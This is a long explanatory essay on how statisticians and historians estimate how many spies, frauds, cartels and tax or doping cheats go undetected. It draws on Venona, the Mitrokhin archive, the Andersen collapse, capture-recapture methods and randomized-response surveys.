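Statisticians can estimate how many cases a truncated dataset will gain later. They developed many of the methods for this in the 1980s for AIDS. A diagnosis could take months, and sometimes years, to pass from a doctor to the national count, so the most recent figures were too low and the epidemic seemed to be slowing down. To correct for this, statisticians measured how quickly reports had arrived for older diagnoses and scaled up the recent counts accordingly.

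People infected through blood transfusions posed a problem closer to that of espionage. Researchers knew the date of each transfusion, but a patient entered their data only after developing AIDS. Those infected recently could appear only if they had fallen ill quickly, just as people who began spying recently can appear only if they were caught quickly. A simple average of the delays would have made the incubation period look much too short. Statisticians dealt with this by comparing each delay only with cases that had begun early enough for a delay of that length to be observed. A patient infected two years before data collection ended can help to show how many people fall ill in the first year rather than the second, but not how many fall ill in the fifth.

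Herbig's list allows a rough version of the correction. Of the 68 known spies who began between 1947 and 1979, the authorities arrested 57 within twenty years of their first act and the other 11 later. The final total for a period might therefore be about 1.19 times the number arrested within twenty years. The list also has 20 people who began between 1990 and 1995, all arrested within twenty years. Multiplying 20 by 1.19 gives about 24, so roughly four more people from those years should still come to light.

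This estimate assumes that lags follow the same pattern in both periods. They may not, because many of the late discoveries in the first group followed the collapse of communist governments in Europe, and an event like that may not happen again. The method also can't allow for lags longer than any in the data. Rocha, who began in 1973 and so belongs to the first group, went undetected for 50 years, 17 years longer than the longest lag on Herbig's list.

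More basically, the method counts only spies who are eventually discovered. Suppose the authorities missed another 200 spies from 1947 to 1979 and will never find them. Neither the 57 nor the 11 would change, and the estimate for the later group would still be 24. The correction uses the number of spies discovered so far to estimate how many will ever be discovered. Estimating how many people spied would still require the detection probability.

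Health officials could partly overcome this limit for AIDS by searching separate hospital and death records for patients who had never been reported. A security service has no comparable records of the spies it has missed unless it obtains the other side's files.

### What a long delay does prove

The safeguards around a caught spy failed for at least as long as the lag before discovery. Montes worked at the DIA for 16 years while spying for Cuba. In that time she passed a polygraph test, and a colleague's report about her led to nothing. Those safeguards could therefore miss a working agent for 16 years, however many other spies there were. The lag should end when the spy is identified rather than arrested, because investigators often wait while they gather evidence. In Lipka's case the difference was almost three years.

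Lags also prove that earlier counts were incomplete, and they give a minimum for the number of people missed. In 1985, which the press called the year of the spy, the authorities arrested 11 Americans for espionage, a record. Herbig's list shows that by the end of that year at least 33 other people, three times as many, had begun spying and had not yet been arrested. They included Hanssen, Montes, Lipka and Aldrich Ames. Some had already stopped, and the authorities may have suspected a few of them.

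Rocha's arrest in 2023 raised the figure from 33 to 34. Later arrests can raise it again, and it can fall only if someone on the list turns out to be innocent or to have begun later than Herbig thought. It will take decades to establish a similar minimum for the present day.

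## What did opened archives and defectors reveal about those who were missed?

A spy whom the FBI never suspects may still have a file in Moscow. His handlers give him a cover name, pay him and report what he delivers, whether or not anyone in Washington has noticed him. An adversary's own records can therefore serve as a partial check on counterintelligence, the work of finding and stopping foreign spies. If the records listed every agent in some place and period, then for that place and period:

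**detection probability = agents whom counterintelligence already knew ÷ all agents in the records**

Western governments have obtained information from such records several times, through codebreaking, defectors and the collapse of East Germany. Each time, they learned only part of this fraction.

### The cables that Venona opened

In February 1943 Colonel Carter Clarke of US Army intelligence ordered codebreakers to examine Soviet diplomatic telegrams. According to Haynes and Klehr's *Venona*, he had heard rumours that Stalin might make a separate peace with Germany. The codebreakers produced their first readable text in 1946 and found no evidence of peace talks. Many of the telegrams came from KGB officers in American cities and were about spies.

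Soviet clerks turned each message into numbers with a codebook, then added random numbers from a sheet in a one-time pad. If nobody uses a sheet twice, no codebreaker can recover the message. But the Soviets had manufactured extra copies of some sheets, so two messages sometimes carried the same random numbers. When codebreakers found such a pair, which they called a match, they could subtract one message from the other to cancel the random numbers, then try to work out the two messages from the difference. Messages without a match stayed unreadable.

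Matches were common for some years and cities and rare for others. The counts below come from *Venona*, a once top secret internal history by the U.S. Department of Defense, and some of its totals are estimates. The last two columns give the chance that a spy mentioned in three or ten KGB messages would appear in at least one readable message, assuming every message had the same independent chance of being readable.

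| KGB messages to Moscow | Sent | Read, at least in part | Share read | Spy in 3 messages | Spy in 10 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 1942 | 1,277 | 23 | 1.8% | 5% | 17% |
| New York, 1943 | 1,356 | 205 | 15% | 39% | 81% |
| New York, 1944 | 860 | 418 | 49% | 86% | over 99% |
| New York, 1945 | 1,199 | 51 | 4% | 12% | 35% |
| Washington, 1945 | 2,338 | 36 | 1.5% | 5% | 14% |

Most of the spies who reported through the New York station worked in Washington. Their messages went mainly through New York until 1945, when the KGB's Washington station began sending its own in large numbers. The Americans therefore had their best view of the spies in their own government in 1944 and had lost most of it a year later.

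The internal history argues that the 1944 messages partly make up for gaps in other years. Most people who spied for the New York KGB in 1942 were probably still active two years later, so the 1944 messages may contain nearly all the cover names. That is reasonable for long-serving agents, but not for people who stopped before 1944 or started afterwards. The history also notes that nobody could read the Los Angeles traffic, and that codebreakers made far less progress with the GRU, Soviet military intelligence. Most of the unidentified American cover names appear in three messages or fewer. When so many names appear so rarely, others probably don't appear at all. Statisticians have developed this idea into ways of estimating hidden totals.

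The cables were also only part of what the KGB sent home. Soviet officers sent bulky reports, including most of what their agents supplied, by diplomatic bag, as Benson and Warner (1996) explain in *Venona*, a collection of documents published by the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA).

### How many Americans were in the cables?

Analysts identified 221 of the cover names in the New York KGB traffic and failed to identify another 322. Neither figure is a count of spies, because many of the names belonged to Soviet intelligence officers and some to public figures under no suspicion. President Roosevelt, for example, was KAPITAN, according to NSA's *Venona*, its public brochure on the project.

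The U.S. Department of Defense history uses the cover names to estimate the number of American agents. It counts 145 identified Americans who seemed to be secretly working for the Soviets, including about 20 whom the KGB mentioned only by their real names. It then adds 100 for the unidentified names, which it describes as a guess, for a total of about 245.

Haynes and Klehr count 349 citizens, immigrants and permanent residents who had a covert relationship with Soviet intelligence. Nearly 200 of them remained unidentified except by cover name. One was Quantum, apparently a scientist of some standing, who passed on atomic secrets.

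The two totals differ by about 100, although both come from the same messages. Subtracting the nearly 200 unidentified people from 349 leaves about 150 with known names, close to the 145 in the internal history. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to be about how many of the unidentified cover names belonged to Americans with secret ties to Moscow.

The internal history also warns that a cover name does not prove that an identified person spied. Some of these people may have been helping the FBI. In other cases, a KGB officer proposed a recruitment, but the surviving messages do not show whether it took place. Soviet officers posing as journalists or consular staff also had ordinary conversations with Americans, which can be hard to tell from secret ones. Even so, the history finds little mystery in most cases. If the New York station calls someone a devoted Communist Party member who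 wants to help and is recommended by other agents, the history draws a conclusion without waiting for Moscow's approval.

Some identifications remain in dispute. A message from March 1945 describes ALES, who had worked for Soviet military intelligence since 1935 and had gone to Moscow after the Yalta conference. In 1950 an FBI agent, Robert Lamphere, judged that ALES was probably Alger Hiss, a State Department official who had made that journey. The internal history accepts this, but the decrypted cables contain no other clear reference to Hiss, and he always denied spying. The historian Athan Theoharis, in *The Soviet Espionage Threat*, objects that the KGB records open to researchers do not confirm the case and that the military intelligence files are closed. He also considers some of the NSA's other identifications unreliable. A few wrong names would hardly change an estimate in the hundreds.

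Some of those in the cables were already under suspicion. In 1945 Elizabeth Bentley, a courier for the KGB, went to the FBI and accused several dozen mid-level officials. The decrypted cables later supported much of her account. The government had missed earlier chances to learn about the networks. Benson and Warner write that at least three defectors from Soviet intelligence were in the United States before it entered the war, and could have provided fairly current information if officials had questioned them in depth and protected them well. One of them, Whittaker Chambers, had named Hiss to a State Department official in 1939, with little effect.

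Codebreakers kept working on the old telegrams until 1980, partly because the FBI, the CIA and their allies still hoped to identify more people. The Wilson Center's *Vassiliev Notebooks and Venona Index Concordance* (2014), which combines the telegrams with notes from KGB files, still lists many cover names without real names.

Even the lower estimate of 245 is larger than the 209 people in Herbig's database, which covers 68 years after the war. Applying the wartime rate to later decades would be a mistake, because during the war the Soviet Union was an ally with many officials on American soil, and many Americans wanted to help it. The two counts also use different definitions. But the cables show that a foreign service can recruit hundreds of people while the authorities know about only some of them.

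### The Mitrokhin archive and Melita Norwood

Vasili Mitrokhin, the KGB officer whose files named Robert Lipka, walked into a British embassy in one of the Baltic states in March 1992. He had already offered his material to the Americans without success. As an archivist, he had spent years making notes on KGB foreign intelligence files, and the notes covered 1917 to 1984. One envelope contained details of 645 agents and contacts. *The Mitrokhin Inquiry Report* (2000), by Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, and the government's reply describe what British officials did with the material.

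It gave MI5, the domestic security service, more than 200 leads in the United Kingdom. MI5 already knew about many of these cases. MI5 graded leads from A, for serious and continuing damage, to D, for marginal importance, and most of the new ones were in categories C and D. Some of the people had died or already faced trial. The published report omits the number in category A, and the government has said only that MI5 already knew about "many" of the cases, so we can't calculate a detection probability.

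Still, this looks much better for counterintelligence than the Venona cables do. The government took the notes as evidence that the KGB had long found Britain a very difficult place to work, especially after the expulsion of Soviet officers in 1971. That may be right, but MI5 assigned the grades and supplied much of the evidence about its own record.

The best-known name in the archive was Melita Norwood, a secretary at a metals research association that did some work on nuclear reactors. MI5 had concluded in 1966 that she had spied, long before the press presented her in September 1999 as an atomic spy who had got away with it. According to The Independent's *Espionage*, police almost caught her in 1938, when they broke up a spy ring at Woolwich Arsenal. MI5 had concerns about her in 1945, but not enough to refuse her a security clearance. Her access to secrets ended in 1949, and she lost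 the clearance in 1951.

A Soviet message from September 1945 that mentioned an agent called TINA led MI5 to its conclusion. Codebreakers could read only one week of KGB traffic with London, and that week fell in the same month. Had it fallen at another time, MI5 might never have connected Norwood with TINA.

Mitrokhin's notes largely confirmed an old case for MI5, but they also added that Norwood had recruited a civil servant with the cover name HUNT in 1967, a year after MI5 had reached its conclusion about her. MI5 identified HUNT only after his death. He had been a junior official who did unclassified work, and the KGB thought little of his information.

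Norwood counts as detected based on what MI5 knew, but someone working from public records would have counted her as undetected until 1999. Even after Mitrokhin arrived, investigators overlooked her case for almost five years because they were busy with other leads from his notes and from East German files.

John Symonds, another name in the archive, told the British authorities in the 1980s that he had worked for the KGB, but they did not take him seriously. The archive confirmed that he had been an agent but showed that the KGB did not trust him.

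Mitrokhin's notes are a good source, although they are not original documents. Jack Straw, the home secretary, told Parliament that they had no direct value as evidence in court (Hansard, 1999). He also said that some of the resulting investigations had cleared people's names. The prime minister said the authenticity of Mitrokhin's information was "proved beyond doubt" (Hansard, 2000). British officials had tested the notes mainly against spy cases they already knew about. Because the notes matched those cases, there is reason to believe them about unknown cases too, but each new name still needed an investigation.

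### East Germany's agents in the West

The archives of the Stasi, East Germany's state security ministry, give a much larger figure. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection from those archives, several hundred foreigners and at least 3,000 West Germans were secretly working for the Stasi in 1989. Together they made up less than 2% of its unofficial collaborators, a term that includes people who protected its operations or carried its communications as well as those who stole secrets.

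The 3,000 were still working for the Stasi in 1989, so the figure is close to a count of those who had not yet been caught. It would leave out, for example, anyone West Germany had arrested in 1979 and anyone who had quietly stopped in 1985. The percentage of the 3,000 that West German counterintelligence had found is therefore not a fair estimate of the detection probability. A fair estimate would take everyone who began in a particular period and count how many the authorities had identified before the archives opened.

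Convictions after 1990 can't fill this gap. Courts need evidence that will stand up at trial, so they may be unable to convict an agent identified in an archive. Convictions also don't show whom the authorities had previously suspected. The surviving files are also incomplete, because East Germany's foreign intelligence service destroyed much of its archive as the state collapsed. This is one reason to read "at least 3,000" as a minimum.

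### The CIA's agents in Cuba

In 1987 Florentino Aspillaga, a Cuban intelligence officer, defected and reported that the Cuban government controlled most of the people the CIA believed were its agents in Cuba. Here the betrayed organisation was the CIA, and the insiders were foreigners it had recruited and trusted.

If he was right, more than half of this group were deceiving the CIA, a far higher base rate than anyone would suggest for American clearance holders. The CIA had presumably suspected few of them, since it had no reason to keep running an agent it knew was deceiving it.

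A review in The New Republic claims more broadly that the Chinese, Cubans, Czechs and East Germans either had recruited agents inside the CIA or had turned all the spies the agency thought it was running against them. The claim combines two kinds of penetration and gives no number for either, so it adds little to Aspillaga's report as a measure of what the CIA had missed.

Aspillaga had worked inside the Cuban service, so he was in a position to know. But he was one man, and defectors have an incentive to bring important news. A false report would also have helped Cuba, because it could have persuaded the CIA to abandon its genuine agents. Such suspicions can also do great damage. James Angleton, the CIA's counterintelligence chief, believed that every Soviet defector after 1961 was a double agent and that the agency was full of Soviet moles. According to the review, his search ruined loyal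 officers and the plot he feared was imaginary.

### How many spies did foreign sources expose?

*Be Aware* estimates that defectors and sources inside foreign services exposed about half of the cleared Americans arrested for espionage. *Treason 101*, an older US government security guide, gives the same estimate in the same words. Neither states how many cases the estimate is based on or how they were classified.

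The claim about foreign sources probably describes roughly the years 1945 to 1998, which were mostly the Cold War. The guides' percentages for early arrests of cleared Americans (26% before any damage, 47% within the first year) match those in Fischer's *Espionage by the Numbers*, which used a government database. *Espionage by the Numbers* covers that period, but its figures are for all 148 offenders, whether or not they held a clearance.

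If it is roughly right, foreign sources mattered even more for spies who got past the first contact. The FBI usually caught beginners by watching embassies or by posing as the buyer. Suppose that none of the 26% stopped at the first attempt owed their arrest to a foreign source. Then the 50% whom sources exposed must all come from the other 74%, and they make up about two-thirds of it. (This puts together a figure for cleared Americans and one for all offenders, so it is only a rough guide.)

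Taylor and Snow emphasise wiretaps and the spies' own blunders instead. The two accounts are more compatible than they seem, because a single arrest often has several causes. A foreign source may name a spy without providing evidence that can be used in court, so investigators then need a wiretap or a sting to get it. After identifying Ames, the FBI took almost a year to prepare for his arrest. Someone counting causes could credit the arrest to the original lead or to the evidence that made it possible.

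Public accounts may also understate the role of foreign sources, because governments try to protect them. Benson and Warner write that for almost 30 years after 1948 the public heard virtually nothing about the Venona codebreaking beyond one remark by Elizabeth Bentley. A researcher using public accounts in the 1960s could hardly have known how much the atomic spy cases of the early 1950s owed to decrypted cables. Haynes and Klehr credit the cables with identifying most of the Soviet spies whom American counterintelligence uncovered between 1948 and the mid-1950s.

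The share of known spies exposed by foreign sources, even if large, does not show how good detection was overall. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 spies. In the first, domestic security checks expose 300 and foreign sources expose another 300. In the second, each method exposes 50. Foreign sources expose half of the known spies in both countries, but the first country catches 60% of its spies and the second catches 10%.

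Either country would catch half as many if it lost its sources, even if its own checks stayed the same. Unlike embassy surveillance, the timing of a KGB archivist bringing out his notes is outside the FBI's control, so a good record in one period may not carry over to the next, or from one adversary to another.

Spies can also betray the sources who might expose them. Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen betrayed almost every Russian agent working for the United States, according to a review in The New Republic. The review also reports that the CIA warned its staff that adversaries including China and Iran had captured, killed or turned dozens of its informants in recent years. Losing informants makes it harder to judge how many spies those countries have in the United States, so a fall in arrests would be poor evidence that there were fewer.

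Cuba may show what happens when this route is closed. If Havana controlled most of the CIA's Cuban agents, those agents were unlikely to reveal who was working for Cuba in Washington. Ana Montes and Manuel Rocha were both spying for Cuba when Aspillaga defected, and the authorities arrested Montes 14 years later and Rocha 36 years later. Two cases can't prove the connection, and other Cuban spies may have gone undetected for different reasons. But an American official who judged the danger from Cuba by the number of spies exposed would have been relying on a method of detection that Havana had largely disabled.

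### Agents who existed only on paper

Even a complete archive covers only one service and a limited period. Mitrokhin's notes end in 1984, shortly before Ames began selling secrets. The GRU, which ran its own networks in the United States, has not opened its files. Theoharis leaves open whether new documents would only add detail to the available Soviet records or reveal much that those records leave out.

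An archive can also make agents look more valuable than they were. Haynes and Klehr describe the group around Nathan Gregory Silvermaster, a government employee in Washington, as a highly productive spy ring. Theoharis points out that the United States was officially giving the Soviet Union, its wartime ally, much of the same information about industrial production and military strength. MI5 calculated that Norwood's material could have saved the Soviet bomb project a few weeks at most, because she had access to British work and the Soviets had copied an American reactor design. But these judgements are about damage, and someone who supplied worthless secrets still belongs in a count of betrayals.

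Occasionally the files list people who supplied nothing. In the 1930s a freelance journalist with the cover name Leo told the KGB that he had three sources in the State Department, called Willie, Daniel and Albert. The KGB paid $15,000 a year for Willie, $500 a month for Daniel and $400 a month for Albert. It later found that all the information came from Willie and that Leo had been keeping the money for the other two. It stopped those payments but kept using Leo for several more years. A researcher who had seen only the early reports would have counted two State Department spies too many.

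## How can the number never caught be estimated?

A security service can't arrange for an enemy archivist to defect. Researchers who study corporate fraud, price-fixing, tax evasion and doping have no equivalent archive, but they have found other ways to estimate how much goes undetected.

### When one group suddenly comes under suspicion

In October 2001 the energy company Enron acknowledged an inquiry by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. Within weeks the scandal spread to Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, which checked the accounts of about a fifth of America's large listed companies. Andersen collapsed, and its clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for old frauds. Journalists and short-sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) also searched the same companies for another fraud like Enron's.

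Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. They counted only frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Andersen's fall was a surprise, so no company could have cleaned up its accounts in anticipation.

In each group, the share of companies with a known fraud is the base rate multiplied by the detection probability. Dividing one group's share by the other's gives:

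**known rate among other firms ÷ known rate among Andersen clients = (base rate × detection probability, other firms) ÷ (base rate × detection probability, Andersen clients)**

If fraud was equally common in the two groups, and the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among Andersen's clients, then the rate of known fraud among those clients is the true rate for both groups. Dividing the other firms' rate of known fraud by this true rate gives the probability that a fraud is detected in ordinary times.

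Suppose there are 1,000 companies in each group. The table shows what happens when both assumptions hold and when either one fails:

| | Andersen clients: real frauds | Found | Other firms: real frauds | Found | Estimated detection | True detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both assumptions hold | 100 | 100 | 100 | 33 | 33% | 33% |
| Scrutiny misses a fifth | 100 | 80 | 100 | 33 | 41% | 33% |
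| Andersen clients cheated more | 150 | 150 | 100 | 50 | 33% | 50% |

In the second row, the estimate of detection is too high. New auditors surely missed some frauds, so Dyck and colleagues treat their figure as an upper bound on detection and the amount of hidden fraud they infer from it as a minimum. Greater vigilance at other companies after Enron would also make the estimate too high. But if Andersen's clients were more fraudulent to begin with, the bound fails, as the third row shows.

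The study used four measures of misconduct. Its authors also repeated the comparison for 2004–06, when the extra scrutiny should have faded and the ratio should have returned to about 1:

| Measure | Cases, to end of 2003 | Estimated detection probability | Same ratio, 2004–06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud exposed by auditors | 21 | 0.29 | not measured |
| Corrected accounts (restatements), excluding clerical errors | 168 | 0.34 | 1.12 |
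| Securities fraud lawsuits | 63 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| SEC accounting enforcement | 59 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

The paper's best estimate is that 33% of frauds are detected (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%) and two in three are not. This estimate pools the first two measures because new auditors were most likely to find problems in the accounts.

Dyck and colleagues used lawsuits to estimate how common fraud is. In an average year, 3.4% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later led to a substantial settlement. Dividing by 0.33, the estimated share of frauds that come to light, gives 10%, with an interval of 7% to 14%. The ratio of 0.47 calculated from the lawsuits would have given 7%. They prefer 0.33 because even an alert auditor will seldom notice something like the price-fixing between the auction houses Sotheby's and Christie's, which led to one of the lawsuits. That is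 a fair reason to distrust 0.47, but using 0.33 assumes that frauds outside the accounts normally come to light as often as frauds inside them, and the experiment can't test that.

#### Were Andersen's clients different?

Andersen had a bad reputation by 2002, so it is surprising to assume that its clients were as honest as other companies. Dyck and colleagues found no significant difference in known misconduct between the two groups for 1998–2000. For example, auditors had exposed fraud at 1.9% of Andersen's clients and 2.0% of other companies, while restatements affected 16.4% and 13.7%, respectively. This supports the assumption less than it seems to, because a lax auditor's clients could have had more hidden fraud without having more known fraud.

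Andersen's clients also scored no worse than other companies on two formulas that look for signs of manipulation in published accounts. These formulas can score companies that nobody has caught, but researchers designed one of them to predict SEC enforcement, so it picks out companies that resemble those already caught.

The 2004–06 comparison is more persuasive. If Andersen's clients had been inherently more dishonest, they should have continued to produce more scandals, but they did not have more restatements or SEC enforcement actions. They did not have unusually few either, which suggests that the scrutiny had exposed frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden, rather than just exposing them sooner. The lawsuit results are largely inconclusive because, with 53 cases, a ratio of 0.63 is compatible with both 1 and the original 0.47.

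The ratio from the smallest sample, frauds exposed by auditors, is also sensitive to which industries are included. Leaving out communications and transport companies raises it from 0.29 to 0.59. The same exclusion barely changes the restatement ratio, which becomes 0.36. The restatement ratio largely determines the pooled estimate of 0.33 because it is based on eight times as many cases.

A restatement need not involve fraud. Applied to restatements, the estimated detection probability of 0.33 implies that 41% of large companies were misreporting in an average year, but Dyck and colleagues do not call all of that misreporting severe. Even the lawsuits concern only alleged fraud, because companies settle before a court can rule on intent. Dyck and colleagues dropped cases that judges dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. If lawyers could still extract settlements above that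 threshold from innocent former Andersen clients, the count of frauds at those companies would be too high and the estimated detection probability too low.

Some frauds would have escaped even a determined new auditor. Until 2005 outsiders did not understand that executives were backdating their stock options to days when the share price was low. Dyck and colleagues cite a later study that found suspiciously lucky grants at 12% of listed firms. They also cite a statistical model of accounting manipulation that puts the detection probability at 0.06, though it uses a much wider definition of misconduct. One in three is a reasonable upper estimate of the share of accounting problems detected at large American companies around 2002, and there is no reason to expect the same figure for spies.

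#### Using the method on insiders

An intelligence service would need two similar groups of staff, one under ordinary checks and one that some event exposed to much closer scrutiny for reasons unrelated to loyalty. Re-examining everyone approved by a contractor who had faked background checks would resemble the Andersen case, but the faked checks may have let in more betrayers, as in the third row of the first table. A better opportunity would arise if a new tool for searching old printing and access logs reached some offices two years before others, provided nobody chose those offices because they looked suspicious.

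Comparing people under ordinary checks with people screened by a new tool would require large groups. If one person in 2,000 is a betrayer and ordinary checks catch 10% of betrayers, a group of 100,000 would include 50 betrayers, five of them known. If the new tool exposed most of the 50 in a second group of the same size, the difference would be clear. An agency of 5,000 people might have only two or three betrayers, too few for a meaningful ratio. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for spies.

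### Estimating a total from two incomplete lists

Ecologists who want to know how many fish live in a lake catch some, mark them and put them back. Later they catch some more. If a fifth of the second catch carries marks, the first catch probably took about a fifth of the fish in the lake. This is capture–recapture, and in its simplest form the estimated total is:

**N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m**

Here *n₁* and *n₂* are the sizes of the two catches, and *m* is the number of fish that appear in both.

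Lists of people can take the place of catches. Suppose a service's own checks have identified 60 spies and a defector brings a list of 50, 20 of whom are among the 60. The estimated total is 60 × 50 ÷ 20, or 150. The two lists together name 90 different people, so about 60 remain unknown. The service had already found 20 of the defector's 50, so its estimated detection probability is 40%.

A foreign archive doesn't have to be complete to estimate what share of agents were caught, as long as it is a fair sample of them. MI5 could have estimated this share from Vasili Mitrokhin's British leads.

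The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't change a person's chance of being on the other. This will often be false for spies. Imagine 200 spies, half of them careless and half careful. Each list includes 50% of the careless and 10% of the careful, and the two lists are otherwise unrelated. Each list then has 60 names, and 26 people are on both (25 careless and one careful). The formula gives 60 × 60 ÷ 26, or about 138 spies. Since the lists together name 94, the estimate implies that 44 are missing, when the true number is 106. The estimate would also leave out any spies who could never get onto either list.

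The error can also go the other way. If a defector's list names only agents who are still working, nobody arrested in earlier years can be on it. The overlap will then be too small and the estimated total too large.

#### Companies that fix prices more than once

Ormosi (2011), in *A tip of the iceberg?*, applied a more elaborate version of this method to cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree on prices. He used European Commission cases up to 2005, which involved 492 companies, 94 of them repeat offenders. Each year of enforcement counts as one catch. A company the Commission exposes is in effect marked and released, since it stays in business and may join another cartel.

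The repeat offenders reveal the misses. If the Commission exposed a company in 1990 and again in 1994, the model treats it as still catchable in 1992, so its absence from the 1992 cases is a failure of detection. Suppose ten companies have records on both sides of 1992 and the Commission exposed one of them that year. The chance of detection in 1992 would be roughly 10%. Ormosi's model combines all such histories and allows for companies that drop out. For a company exposed in the first and third of four years, the probability of that history is:

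**φ(1 − p) × φp × [(1 − φ) + φ(1 − p)]**

Here *p* is the yearly chance of detection and *φ* is the chance that a company remains catchable until the next year. He lets both vary, but constant values make the formula easier to read. The terms describe a company remaining catchable but escaping detection in the second year, remaining catchable and getting caught in the third, and then either dropping out or escaping again in the fourth. A computer searches for the values of *p* and *φ* that make all the observed histories most likely.

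The estimated yearly chance of detection stayed below 20% in all but three years and was often below 10%. Ormosi considers this an upper bound, because it describes companies that the Commission caught at least once, and those it never caught were presumably harder to catch. He summarizes the result as less than a fifth of all cartels discovered, but the estimate is a yearly chance, so the share eventually caught can be much higher. At 15% a year, the Commission would catch 56% of companies that remained catchable for five years.

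In the year after getting caught, only 29% of companies remained catchable, compared with 88% in other years. The rest may have stopped fixing prices, gone out of business or become so careful that nobody caught them again. The last explanation would alarm a competition authority, but the model provides no way to distinguish it from the other two.

Ormosi reports that Bryant and Eckard used how long caught cartels lasted to estimate that a cartel in the United States had at most a 13% to 17% chance of getting caught each year between 1961 and 1988. Their figure is a ceiling because it comes only from caught cartels, and much the same problem makes the lags of caught spies a poor guide to the rest. A later study, *The economic impact of cartels and anti-cartel enforcement*, calculates cautious bounds without assuming that observed cartels are typical of the others. It finds that undetected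 cartels do at least twice as much harm as detected ones.

Ormosi suggests using his method on corruption, tax evasion and drink driving, wherever there are enough repeat offenders. It doesn't work for spies, because a convicted spy never gets his clearance back. But an employee who takes documents home may get a warning and keep his job. An employer could apply the method to offences like that, or compare who is caught by two separate checks, such as bag searches and printing records. An estimate for spies needs a second list from another source.

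### Could the lists of Soviet agents support an estimate?

There are two long lists of Soviet agents in the United States. One comes from Venona, the Soviet cables that American codebreakers partly read. The other comes from notebooks in which Alexander Vassiliev, a Russian journalist, copied and summarised KGB files. They overlap most for the 1940s, and the Wilson Center has published an index to both. According to its introduction, the two sources give the same real name for nearly 200 cover names. The notebooks identify more than 60 cover names left unidentified in the cables, and the cables identify nearly 30 left unidentified in the notebooks.

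Treating these as two lists makes the formula's estimate far too low. The lists would have about 260 and 230 entries, with 200 in common, so the formula would give a total of 299. The sources have already identified about 290 between them, which would leave hardly anyone missing, yet more than half of the cover names in the same index are still unidentified, which is at least another 290.

The calculation goes wrong because all of these cover names appear in both sources. The three numbers only count the names by which source reveals the person behind them. The formula requires the number of agents who appear only in the cables and the number who appear only in the notebooks, which the introduction doesn't give.

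The index counts cover names, which don't correspond one-to-one with agents. Julius Rosenberg, who ran a spy ring, had three, while four different people were called "Smith" at one time or another. "Achilles" refers to Karl Dunts in the notebooks, but in the cables it probably refers to Arthur Adams, who worked for Soviet military intelligence. A researcher who matched the lists by cover name alone would count some agents several times and treat some different people as the same person.

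Even if someone went through the index entry by entry and counted the Americans who were working for the KGB between 1943 and 1945, the two sources would not be independent. Some passages in the notebooks are the full text of cables that the codebreakers read only in part, so one document can put a person on both lists. Removing those passages would still leave the problem of the careless and careful spies in another form, because an agent whom KGB officers wrote about constantly is likely to appear in both sources, while one whom they mentioned twice may be in neither. The estimate would probably be too low, and it would exclude agents who worked for military intelligence.

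The published totals don't provide a defensible figure for overlap, so they can't be used to estimate how many insiders were never caught. A careful count might give a useful minimum, but nobody appears to have published one.

### Checking people at random

A tax office that audits only suspicious returns learns about the kinds of cheating it already suspects. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) therefore also audits a random sample of individual tax returns. Some groups are more likely to be selected than others, but the IRS knows the probabilities and can adjust for them. It can then use the share of tax that went unreported in the sample to estimate the share for everyone, without the selection bias of ordinary enforcement.

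Random selection doesn't help when an auditor looks at a false return and sees nothing wrong. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) reports that random audits for 2014–16 implied that individuals underreported their taxes by $145 billion a year. After the IRS adjusted for what its examiners missed, the figure was $278 billion. By the IRS's estimate, the audits detected only about 52% of the underreported tax.

The adjustment relies on differences between examiners. For example, if one examiner finds an average of $1,000 in unpaid tax per return and another finds $600 in similar returns, the second is presumably missing at least $400. But comparing examiners can't reveal evasion that all of them miss, and the IRS acknowledges that even its best examiners may not consistently find everything in complex returns. GAO criticised the agency for not investigating why the undetected amount was so large, and noted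 that the published estimates don't include margins of error.

Even random audits predictably miss some cases. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* found that random audits between 2006 and 2013 missed most of the sophisticated evasion through offshore intermediaries and through businesses whose profits are taxed on their owners' returns, and so understated evasion among the richest people. A random audit for spies would probably also find a clerk who keeps documents in his desk more easily than a well-trained agent who memorises them.

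The IRS also can't reliably separate deliberate evasion from honest mistakes. An employer who searched staff at random would likewise have to decide whether someone with a classified page in their briefcase had taken it deliberately or by mistake.

To apply the method to espionage, an intelligence service would have to choose cleared staff at random and investigate each one as thoroughly as if it already had a reason to suspect them. If one person in 2,000 is a spy, 40,000 such investigations would include about 20 spies, and investigators would miss some of them, as routine clearance checks have done. The service would therefore need a separate measure of the share of spies its investigations detect, perhaps from planted cases. No service is publicly known to have estimated espionage this way.

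More common offences are much easier to audit. For example, bag searches at exits could measure how often people carry documents out, but only if guards chose people at random, gave no warning and recorded the searches that found nothing.

### Asking people who have reason to lie

Cheats know the most about undetected cheating, but they may not admit to it even in an ordinary anonymous survey. Researchers therefore sometimes use randomised response, a method that relies on chance to keep any single answer from revealing whether that person cheated.

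*Doping in two elite athletics competitions assessed by randomized-response surveys* (Ulrich, Pope and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of 2,167 athletes at two events in 2011, the World Championships in South Korea and the Pan-Arab Games in Qatar. Each athlete thought of someone whose date of birth they knew. If that person was born between the 1st and the 10th of a month, the athlete answered a harmless question about whether the birthday fell in the first half of the year. Otherwise, the athlete answered whether they had knowingly doped in the past 12 months. The researchers saw only "yes" or "no" and could not know which question the athlete had answered.

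They could still work out the total. About a third of athletes get the harmless question, and half of those should answer yes. So:

**share answering yes = (1/3 × 1/2) + (2/3 × share who doped)**

If 300 of 1,000 athletes answer yes, about 167 of those answers should be about birthdays. The other 133 come from the roughly 667 people who got the doping question, so 20% of that group doped.

This method estimated that 43.6% of athletes at the World Championships (95% interval 39.4% to 47.9%) and 57.1% at the Pan-Arab Games (52.4% to 61.8%) had doped in the past year. The University of Tübingen, where Ulrich works, reports that 0.5% of biological tests were positive at the World Championships and 3.6% at the Pan-Arab Games.

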